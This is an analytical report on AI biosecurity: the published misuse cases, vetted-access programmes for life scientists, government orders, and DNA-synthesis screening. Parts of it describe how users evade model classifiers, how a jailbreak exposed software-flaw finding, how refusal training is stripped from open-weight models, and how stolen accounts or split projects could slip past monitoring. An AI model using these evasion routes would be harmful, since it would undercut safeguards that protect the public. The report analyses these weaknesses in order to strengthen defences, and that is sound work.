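Koblentz mainly objected that the published evidence does not show what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He did not consider it suspicious in itself to study the pathogens that Anthropic described, because they already circulate in various parts of the world and threaten public health. Other scientists were more dismissive. Wain-Hobson reports in *Anthropic Park 2* that the biologist Kristian Andersen told the journal *Science* the work was "just basic research". The *Science* report also included a worry that companies such as Anthropic could decide which research was dangerous and "just shut it down".

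Some sceptics also doubted that Claude had made much difference. The virologist Marc Eloit, whom Wain-Hobson also quotes, thought that scientists could have achieved everything in the cases without AI, but that AI put such methods within reach of more people. Anthropic itself judged Claude's help in the bird flu case to be limited. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, and explicitly not as evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

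Others have described the cases in stronger terms than Anthropic did. Weber called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, a claim well beyond what Anthropic said it knew. In Gounder's summary of the orthopoxvirus case, the researcher was trying to help the viruses evade immune defences, whereas Anthropic describes an application focused on weakening the viruses. These accounts support the sceptics' concern that publishing ambiguous cases under the heading of biological misuse makes ordinary research look like a threat, even if the original wording is careful.

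Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function research, replies most directly, arguing that conscientious scientists doing basic research don't hide who they are or circumvent safeguards. In his view, Koblentz is asking for context that the users withheld. His argument is a reasonable defence of the bans, because a company can't give users the benefit of the doubt on facts they concealed. It is weaker as evidence of bad intent, since scientists in blocked countries could not have used Claude openly.

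It may also overstate how similar the cases were. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic suspected that the researchers in each case either had ties to a government or military in a restricted country or had deliberately concealed their location and identity, so the five cases may not all have shown both signs.

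In an earlier essay, *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson goes further and argues that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is to threaten or do harm. Anthropic disagrees, saying that similar research could certainly contribute to better vaccines and treatments. Wain-Hobson also notes that scientists openly published comparable bird flu work in 2012 and 2013, and asks why anyone would repeat it. But the precedent also shows that civilian scientists have done such research for reasons unrelated to weapons.

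The sceptics' objections are weaker against the bans than against the other things Anthropic did with the cases. A scientist banned by mistake lost access to a tool that Anthropic had never offered in that country. The consequences are more serious if governments act on the company's suspicions or if the public comes to see a whole field as weapons work. An independent check on the evidence would be most useful in those situations.

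### Why the cases give no rates

The five cases, which span about eight months, do not show how common such misuse is. Anthropic chose them as notable and novel examples and warns that they are not typical. It does not say how many accounts it investigated, how many it cleared or how many scientists used Claude for similar research. The number of projects it failed to notice is also unknown, and its classifier let most of the work through in three of the five cases.

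Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This is closer to a systematic count, but it covers only activity that the company could link to those institutions. Anthropic does not say how many of the efforts had dual-use potential, and that number would not measure misuse, because dual-use research can be legitimate.

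The cases can't provide an error rate either, because the rate depends on what counts as an error. All five bans were correct under Anthropic's regional policy if it was right about where the users were. But if a ban is meant to stop people who are developing weapons, anywhere from none to all five could have been mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know how many.

Anthropic concludes from the orthopoxvirus and toxin cases, which its classifiers let through, that it can safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to users it has checked beforehand. This argument does not depend on a rate. The users in these cases hid their institutions and purposes, so whether vetting would work better than classifiers depends on how well a developer can verify that information.

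## Exemptions for vetted scientists, from first promises to working programmes (2025 and 2026)

Anthropic has let some customers bypass its biology classifiers since it introduced them in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy permitted such exemptions if the company set criteria for trusted users and showed that other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy's examples of such controls were user vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response procedures.

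### The exemptions of 2025

Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations it already had a relationship with. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said it verified that each organisation was legitimate, took basic security measures and had a record of following the usage policy. Staff vetted customers by hand, and each customer needed a business reason for the exemption. An exemption switched off certain classifier actions, but Anthropic kept monitoring the customer and could turn the classifiers back on if it found misuse or work outside the exemption's scope.

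These criteria mostly test whether an organisation is a good customer. They don't include a biosafety committee's approval of the project or the intended users' training, though Anthropic may have asked about both. An organisation's long record of harmless use is also weak evidence about an employee who joined last month, and a new biotechnology company has no record.

In its safeguards report, Anthropic considered two ways to abuse an exemption. An attacker could get approved as a trusted customer or exploit an existing one, for example by stealing an API key, the password-like code a program uses to access the model. Anthropic judged such abuse unlikely because it vetted customers, required them to meet security standards, monitored their use and searched for leaked keys.

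Anthropic gave no measurements to support this judgement. It had paid outsiders to attack its classifiers for thousands of hours, but it reported no comparable test of the vetting, such as a fake application from an invented company. The judgement was still reasonable in 2025, when the filters covered a narrow range of content and few customers needed an exemption. Once Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5, every working biologist became a potential applicant. Each new exemption adds accounts that someone could steal and people who might misuse their access.

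The company also promised that if it learned of something that could seriously weaken its case, such as leaks of exempt customers' keys, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That deadline is sensible for revising a procedure, but a thief with a working key could get a great deal of help in that time, so the protection depends on how quickly staff can disable the key.

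### OpenAI's separate routes

OpenAI built several access programmes, which differ in who can apply and which models they offer. It planned the first after launching ChatGPT agent in July 2025, when it acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. These institutions request an application form from their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use of the model.

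Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, including part of what OpenAI's filters class as high-risk dual-use biology. The system still blocks content associated with weaponisation or other acute risks for all users, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

Trusted Access for Biology Research covers OpenAI's mainline models and is open to more organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation can apply without an existing account or signed agreement. Applicants must give a verifiable identity and affiliation, show that they may apply on the organisation's behalf, and describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI can request more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

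The customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. These can include developing vaccines and diagnostics, analysing genomes, supporting laboratory research, supervised teaching and regulatory work. The customer must tell OpenAI about any material change to the information in its application. Giving false information is a serious breach of contract.

The terms make the customer responsible for much of the monitoring. OpenAI asks the customer about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks "where appropriate", and a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It also agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use of the access credentials that broke the terms, unless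 it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

That last clause gives an institution a financial reason to watch its accounts, though financial liability is unlikely to deter someone planning a catastrophe. The rest depends on the customer answering honestly, because OpenAI can ask for proof but the terms don't commit it to inspecting anything. A front company with a good lawyer might find the form as easy to complete as a company with a good compliance department would.

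OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind, which it introduced in April 2026 with its own access process. In May it added Rosalind Biodefense, a route for defensive work. Keeping these models separate lets OpenAI restrict them without blocking anything in the products that everyone else uses. But OpenAI also treats its mainline models as High in biology, so it still has to filter them and vet the organisations that want looser filters.

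### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected to admit some researchers to an access programme within weeks. On 27 August, it was still setting up the programme with the US government, although the first participants had enrolled. The beta opened in September.

In the August announcement, Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for a year. Scientists qualified if they led a research group at an academic or non-profit institution, and they could then add the rest of their laboratory. Anthropic verified the leader's position, but biologists and chemists who passed this check still got only Opus models. The company evidently does not consider a verified position sufficient for access to its strongest biology model.

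Members of the Life Sciences Verification Program use Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable. At the September launch of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the programme's safeguards were designed for professional research and development, while all safeguards outside the life sciences stayed in place. A virologist with access to Mythos would therefore still be subject to the cybersecurity filter.

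Press accounts of the beta describe two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a whole team and needs renewal every year. A high-risk grant covers a single project, needs renewal every six months, and lifts the life-science blocks. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as it stood in late November, invites life scientists to apply but does not describe the grants, so these details rest on the press accounts.

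The programme relies on offline monitoring, and to support this, Anthropic's 30-day storage rule applies to Mythos customers by default. The monitor can compare conversations with the project that Anthropic approved, which it cannot do for ordinary users. A request about growing a respiratory virus is weak evidence of misuse by itself, but stronger evidence if the approved project concerns plant enzymes.

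Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leave the logs with the customer, should eventually replace this storage for customers who want it. Until then, Anthropic lets eligible members of its cybersecurity programme who already had zero data retention keep it when using Mythos 5.2. The company mentions no similar exception for life scientists. That makes sense if monitoring is the main safeguard left once access is granted, although drug companies may be as worried as banks about protecting their secrets.

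The US government has had a lot of influence over who gets Mythos, but its exact role is unclear. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 after the export-control order of June 2026 and restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved this. Anthropic describes the life-science programme as a partnership with the government and says it coordinates with officials on expanding access. It is not clear from the August and September announcements whether officials examine individual applicants or only agreed to the general rules.

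In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic wanted to admit international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the life-science programme as "recently expanded" and invites applications from organisations doing beneficial biomedical research, so a scientist working alone has no obvious way to apply. The beta reportedly excluded people who use Claude through third-party cloud platforms. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research for anyone outside the programme.

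| Programme | Who can apply | What a grant changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions, 2025 | Organisations with an established relationship | Switches off certain classifier actions | Monitoring, and the right to restore the classifiers |
| OpenAI's Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Gives more detail on dual-use subjects | Blocks on weaponisation, and monitoring |
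| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations, including new customers | Opens mainline models to approved biology work | Customer's own oversight, and a duty to report misuse within 24 hours |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Organisations, at first only in the US | Gives access to Mythos for professional research | Other safeguards, and 30-day data storage by default |

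Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Google DeepMind will also look to provide trusted access to its Gemini models in connection with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab.

### What a scientist gains from an exemption

The value of an exemption depends on how much more a scientist can do with it than without it, which seems to vary a lot from task to task. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. At those rates, a laboratory that can afford to test 20 designs would get about ten that bind instead of two or three.

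On Terminal-Bench-Science, a broad test of scientific tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such differences to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. A physicist would gain almost nothing from being granted access to Mythos for this work, but the average score doesn't show how much a virologist would gain.

Anthropic also reported in November that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, while Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Lifting the safeguards on Opus might therefore give protein designers most of what they want without access to Mythos. The company's cybersecurity programme already works this way, offering Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. However, a model that designs proteins nearly as well may also be nearly as dangerous if misused.

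### When a grant is worth the risk

The choice can be written as a comparison between expected harm and benefit. Let p be the chance that someone seriously misuses the grant while it lasts, d the chance that monitoring stops the misuse before it does harm, L the size of the harm and B the benefit of the grant. The developer should grant access if

p × (1 − d) × L < B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant is worth $100,000 to a laboratory and that successful misuse would cost $1 trillion. L is then ten million times B. Without monitoring, the grant is worthwhile only if p is below 1 in 10 million. If monitoring stops nine out of ten attempts (d = 0.9), that threshold rises to 1 in a million.

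The threshold is much easier to meet if the grant gives access to less dangerous capabilities. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, compares the original case with a grant whose worst misuse would do only 10,000 times as much harm as the grant does good.

| Harm compared with benefit | Highest acceptable p, no monitoring | With d = 0.9 | With d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 times | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
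| 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Narrowing the grant raises the acceptable p a thousandfold, while going from no monitoring to very good monitoring raises it a hundredfold. This supports the arrangement described in the press accounts, where most teams get a standard grant and the life-science blocks are lifted only for a particular project. A protein engineer who never works with viruses loses little if virology stays blocked, and someone who steals the engineer's account gets much less.

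Renewal helps for a similar reason, since an approved scientist may leave, change projects or fall under someone else's control. If that happens at a random point in the term and nobody reports it, access continues for another six months on average under a yearly grant and three months under a six-month grant.

The formula is easy to misuse. L should include only harm that the grant makes possible, so it is smaller if the attacker could get the same help from Opus, another company's model or a colleague. Likewise, B should include only the gain over the fallback. B may also be far larger than the value to one laboratory, because a vaccine benefits people outside it. Biodefence research may even reduce the harm from future attacks, which is the best argument for giving such work its own route.

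### Errors in both directions

Wrongly granting access may lead to a catastrophe with loss L, while wrongly denying it forfeits the benefit B. Although L is much larger than B, that alone does not justify refusing almost everyone, because the formula compares expected values and nearly all applicants are harmless. A developer that refuses 10,000 honest scientists is certain to lose 10,000 times B, or $1 billion in the invented example.

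How well vetting has to work depends on who applies. Suppose that one of 10,000 applicants intends serious misuse, and that vetting rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 20% of honest ones. Vetting would then refuse about 2,000 honest scientists and reduce the chance that a given approved applicant is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000. That is still more than ten times the limit of 1 in a million. To reach the limit without refusing more honest scientists, vetting would have to reject more than 99% of malicious applicants.

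That result depends on my choice of one bad applicant in 10,000. Nobody knows the real figure, because serious biological attacks are very rare and there are few cases to count. Even a long record without misuse would prove little. After N independent grants with no misuse, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on p at about 3 ÷ N with 95% confidence. By this rule, a developer would need around three million grants without misuse to show that p is below 1 in a million.

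Past records would also cover different people from those who would apply to a programme that unlocks a powerful model. Such a programme may attract attackers who would never have applied for a laboratory job, and it may put off others who dislike being checked. A malicious applicant can study the published criteria and prepare for them. Misuse might also go undetected, and the developer would then record a success.

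If plausible estimates of p run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the formula can support either refusing or approving the same applicant, depending on the estimate used. It can still show which changes to a programme matter most. Without estimating p, a developer can reduce L by limiting the scope of a grant and can test d by having staff imitate misuse on an exempt account.

The value of d should be questioned more than it usually is, because monitoring has to stop misuse in time, which is harder than detecting it. A monitor has many chances to catch a novice who needs help for two months, but an expert who needs the answer to one hard question may have it within a minute, and banning the account the next morning would be too late. Since vetted users are mostly experts, d could be lower for them than for the public.

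### Stolen accounts and insiders

Someone who steals a vetted scientist's credentials bypasses the vetting, and their misuse is harder to spot because the account is expected to discuss dangerous-looking biology. Monitoring may detect a new location, unusual hours or a sudden change of subject. A patient thief could keep to subjects close to the approved project, which would be easier if the exemption covered a whole team with several lines of research.

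Insiders are harder to catch because their logins are legitimate. In its terms, OpenAI tries to deal with them through the employer, which can see things that no AI company can, such as a scientist who works alone at night or has stopped talking to colleagues. But the employer has reasons not to report what it sees, because the whole institution could lose access and OpenAI reserves the right to suspend a customer without a refund. That right lets OpenAI act quickly, but it may also discourage the early warnings OpenAI needs.

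This approach fails if the institution itself is the danger. Some of the research in the cases Anthropic published in September belonged to national programmes or military institutes. A state weapons laboratory would have a real address, qualified staff, good security and close monitoring of its employees. Limiting access to US organisations reduces this risk, but it also excludes most of the world's biologists, few of whom work on weapons.

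### Why large institutions have an advantage

Several of the requirements are easier for large organisations to meet. A university or drug company probably has a service agreement, an account representative and someone whose job includes managing insider threats. A start-up with five employees may have to give that responsibility to someone who also does unrelated work. It also has so few people that it can hardly separate duties among privileged users, which OpenAI's terms give as an example of an insider-risk control.

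Large institutions are not obviously safer. If every user has the same very small chance of misusing the model, a company with 500 users carries 100 times the risk of a laboratory with five, but it also gets about 100 times the benefit. A large institution therefore deserves preference only if its controls are better in practice. They may well be, but its employees are also more anonymous, while everyone in a five-person laboratory knows what the others are doing.

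The advantage probably has more to do with the work of vetting. A developer can admit 500 scientists by reviewing one large company, but would need a hundred reviews to admit as many from small laboratories. The developer could reduce the imbalance by letting a university or research funder vouch for small groups and take on the reporting duties. That would still leave out independent scientists, who have no institution to vouch for them.

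Anthropic also has its own interests in biology. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes the company's new laboratory near San Francisco and its plans for drug programmes. Anthropic had reportedly bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis sits on Anthropic's board. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, had said it would do preclinical work in areas that drug companies did not find financially attractive.

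That focus limits the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Anthropic decides which drug developers may use its strongest biology model, and it may learn about their research plans from the applications. There is no evidence that it has favoured anyone or misused an application, but a rejected competitor would still have reason to want an outside review of the decision.

### How older systems vet scientists

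Governments and companies had to decide whom to trust with dangerous biological materials long before AI models existed. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs with the Department of Agriculture. Inspectors visit the laboratories, and each person with access must pass an FBI check for legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts at most three years, and a person who fails can appeal. For the most dangerous agents, the institution must also assess each person's suitability and keep reviewing it.

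The AI programmes mostly vet the organisation and leave it to manage its staff. A company can't search criminal or intelligence records as the FBI can, so the government could contribute most by checking named individuals. Whether it does this for Anthropic's programme is not public.

Even the government's checks have limits. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute, who died before the case could go to trial. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an experienced researcher with legitimate reasons to handle anthrax, and he kept working at the institute for years after the attacks.

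Companies that make DNA to order offer a different model. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, check each customer and compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. If a sequence matches, staff ask further questions about who wants it and why. The supplier does not need to give customers a general exemption, because it can judge each suspicious order separately and hold it until it has an answer.

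An AI developer could copy this for the few requests that matter most, by pausing a flagged request until a reviewer had seen the scientist's explanation. It could not do this for every request, because a working biologist may send hundreds of messages a day and expects replies in seconds, while someone ordering DNA already expects to wait for delivery. Splitting is a problem in both fields, since a customer can divide a DNA order among suppliers and an attacker can divide a project among AI accounts.

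Controls on physical materials also have the advantage that a laboratory can count its vials, lock the freezer and notice a break-in. Sharing an AI account is harder to notice because nothing goes missing. However, an AI developer can keep a full record of what a user asked and received, and can cut off access in seconds, though it can't retrieve what the user has already learned.

### Decisions without published results

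As of December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many organisations applied to these programmes, were approved or refused, or appealed. In September, Anthropic referred to its "first participants" and "a set of US organizations" without giving a number. OpenAI's terms for biology access allow the company to take any action it thinks necessary "in its sole discretion" and set out no right of appeal. A refused applicant may be able to write to either company, but would have no published standard for challenging the decision.

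An approval rate is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 95% could mean that the vetting is lax or that only well-known companies apply, and a low rate could mean that the vetting is careful or that many applicants are unqualified. Readers would learn more from the results by type and size of institution, the usual waiting time, the reasons for refusals, and how many grants the company later withdrew. The companies could publish all of this without naming applicants or revealing how their monitors work.

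## What governments decide and what filters cannot reach (2026)

Developers make most decisions about filters, exemptions and bans, but a government can overrule them. The US government did so on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

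According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about cybersecurity, because Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. The statement mentions no biological risk, but the order covered every use, so biologists also lost access to Fable 5.

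The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. So it suspended both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter did not mention Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" suggests a licence, but the government does not seem to have published any standard a model had to meet to get one.

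Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models for such findings would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It still wanted governments to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law. In the government's defence, officials who believe a safeguard has failed may have to act before they have all the facts, though this is a better reason for issuing a temporary order than for leaving it unexplained afterwards.

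### Nationality as a test of access

An online service usually has a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these establishes nationality. The order applied to a French scientist working in Boston but not to an American working in Paris. Blocking by country, which Anthropic already does, would have missed the French scientist and wrongly blocked the American.

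Vetting organisations does not solve the problem either. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, but American universities and drug companies employ many foreign scientists. Under another order like June's, an approved laboratory could comply only if it had recorded each person's nationality and given everyone a separate login. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for this.

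Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on an American at an Army institute, while very few foreign biologists are involved with weapons. A nationality rule makes more sense for keeping technology from a rival state, but a state can get around it by using intermediaries. In one of the cases Anthropic published in September, dozens of scientists in countries the company does not serve used Claude through a single platform.

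### What the law requires of a filter

The European Union and California both have rules for the most capable models, and both leave the filter's settings to the developer.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must assess chemical and biological risks from their most capable models and keep those risks acceptable by criteria that the developers define. Their safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering requests and answers and limiting access to vetted users.

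California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Neither appears to specify an error rate for filters, a procedure for exempting scientists, or a right of appeal for blocked or banned users. The duties they impose are almost all about preventing harm. A developer that blocked every question about biology would probably comply with both. A developer whose filter missed a fifth of dangerous requests might also comply, if its own framework allowed that.

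In July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research that also calls for monitoring AI dangers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes principles that would require researchers, institutions and funders to assess and report risky work, and would put some research off limits. An institution's risk assessment could be useful evidence in an application for vetted access, though the quoted principles don't mention that use.

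After the June dispute, Anthropic also voluntarily promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notice of significant jailbreaks, and its threat-intelligence reports before publication. Officials may therefore read about ambiguous cases, such as the five that Anthropic published in September, before any outside scientist can dispute the company's interpretation.

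### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with £100 million of government money. The lab's initial tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to what appears to be the government's own description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee.

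The companies have promised different things:

- **OpenAI** will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- **Anthropic** will provide up to £100 million in model credits, along with trusted access to models and technical support.
- **Google DeepMind** will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" trusted access to Gemini and its specialised science models.

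The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since developers normally charge more than their own costs. The access may be worth more to the lab than the credits. A month earlier, Anthropic had restricted its strongest biology model to US organisations, so the lab could become an early test of vetted access abroad. The announcement doesn't say which Claude models the lab will get.

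According to Hindustan Times, the lab also aims to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab's initial tasks don't include testing filters, which remains AISI's work. According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, AISI gets another £120 million in the same package, and a further £65 million goes to biological surveillance and countermeasures.

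Keeping the lab separate from AISI is sensible, because the lab will depend on the companies for its main tools and so would be badly placed to judge them. Connections to the companies are already close. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and was previously the prime minister's AI adviser.

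### Models that run without the filter

None of these decisions affects someone who can run a capable model on their own computers. Anyone can download the published weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifier. The developer also can't monitor that person's conversations or close an account.

Refusal training does come with the weights, but users can remove it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Researchers have tried to make safeguards that resist such tampering, but Guerra is unsure whether they will ever succeed. She says many capable actors could remove the safeguards.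 That excludes most novices, but they could use a stripped copy if one capable person published it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. With that lag, models about as capable as Fable 5 at its June launch would have been available for download by October. The estimate is of general ability, and open models could be further behind or closer in practical biology. The largest open models also need expensive hardware. Still, the estimate implies that a filter on any one model protects less over time, because an attacker can increasingly get the same help elsewhere.

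Many leading open-weight models come from China. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the Chinese AI industry as more open-source and therefore harder to govern through safeguards on models. A US or European rule on filters would have little effect on a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

### Biological design tools

Some of the relevant models, called biological design tools, work with genetic sequences or molecular structures instead of ordinary language. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* explains that they can design new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs produced working viruses. These tools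 can be fairly small, as Hindustan Times notes, so an attacker may not need a large computer to run one.

A filter like Anthropic's would be of little use for design tools because it was built to judge conversations. A request to a design tool may contain only a sequence and a desired property, so the filter would have to predict what the resulting molecule does, which is a hard scientific problem. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends pursuing several measures, including filters for the inputs and outputs of design tools. However, if a tool is free to download, users can leave out its filter as easily as they can with an open-weight chatbot.

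Guerra worries more about open tools and data than about those that drug companies already keep private. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), she proposes tiered access, so that only legitimate scientists get the datasets most open to misuse. Owens points out that restricting public data could slow research. Tiered access would also have the same difficulties as vetted access, since someone would have to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

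Filters on general models may still limit the misuse of design tools. A novice probably needs help to choose a tool, run it and interpret the results, and an AI agent can increasingly do all three. A classifier on a hosted model could block that help, but the novice could use an open-weight agent instead.

| Control | Hosted general model | Open-weight general model | Downloadable design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
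| **Refusal training** | Works unless a jailbreak defeats it | Users can remove it cheaply | Mostly irrelevant to sequence inputs |
| **Live classifier** | Runs on the developer's servers | Runs only if the user wants it | Would have to judge biological function |
| **Monitoring and bans** | Possible | Not possible on the user's own computers | Not possible on the user's own computers |
| **DNA-order screening** | Applies if the user orders DNA | Applies if the user orders DNA | Applies if the user orders DNA |

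### RAND's layered strategy

The last row of the table is the main reason biosecurity specialists want defences that don't depend on the model. RAND (2026) published a strategy in August with nine measures. Three restrict dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems. One expands product and customer screening for materials that could go into a weapon. Two detect misuse by monitoring AI use as it happens and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The other three deter attackers through early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks.

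RAND matches these measures to different attackers. Cutting off information or materials may be enough to stop a lone individual with few resources. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises the report's main findings, says that access controls might not stop well-resourced groups such as states. To be deterred, these groups would have to believe that an attack would probably fail or be traced to them.

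Open-weight models make safeguards other than filters more important, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 people want a model's help with a weapon, and that filters stop 90% of those who use hosted models. If all 100 use hosted models, ten get through. If 60 use open-weight models instead, the filters stop only 36 people and 64 get through. DNA screening that catches half of those 64 would stop another 32, whichever models they used.

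Detection is the least ready part of the strategy. An attacker might question several models, order DNA from different companies and buy equipment from others, so that each company sees only something ambiguous. RAND wants a shared system that combines these signals, which no single company could build alone. Most of the signals would come from innocent people, however. A virologist also uses several models and suppliers, and a system that ignored base rates could lead a government to open a file on someone because of a few false alarms. RAND's published summaries give no error rates for such a system.

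### New rules for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have long checked customers and sequences voluntarily. Gammack, who heads one such company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the checks cost money and delay orders, while competitors who skip them may win the business. In a June 2026 open letter, AI and biology experts asked legislators to make screening mandatory. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Mandatory screening would cost these AI companies very little, because the burden falls on DNA suppliers.

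The US government had made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules in May 2025. The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
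- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

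The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test the screening systems by trying to defeat them. Neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 gives a public body that job for AI filters.

The biggest gap is that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers. NTI supports two bills in Congress that could extend screening to them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order short fragments from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many benchtop machines are already in use and fall outside the rules, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for its new duties. All three still see some value in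 screening.

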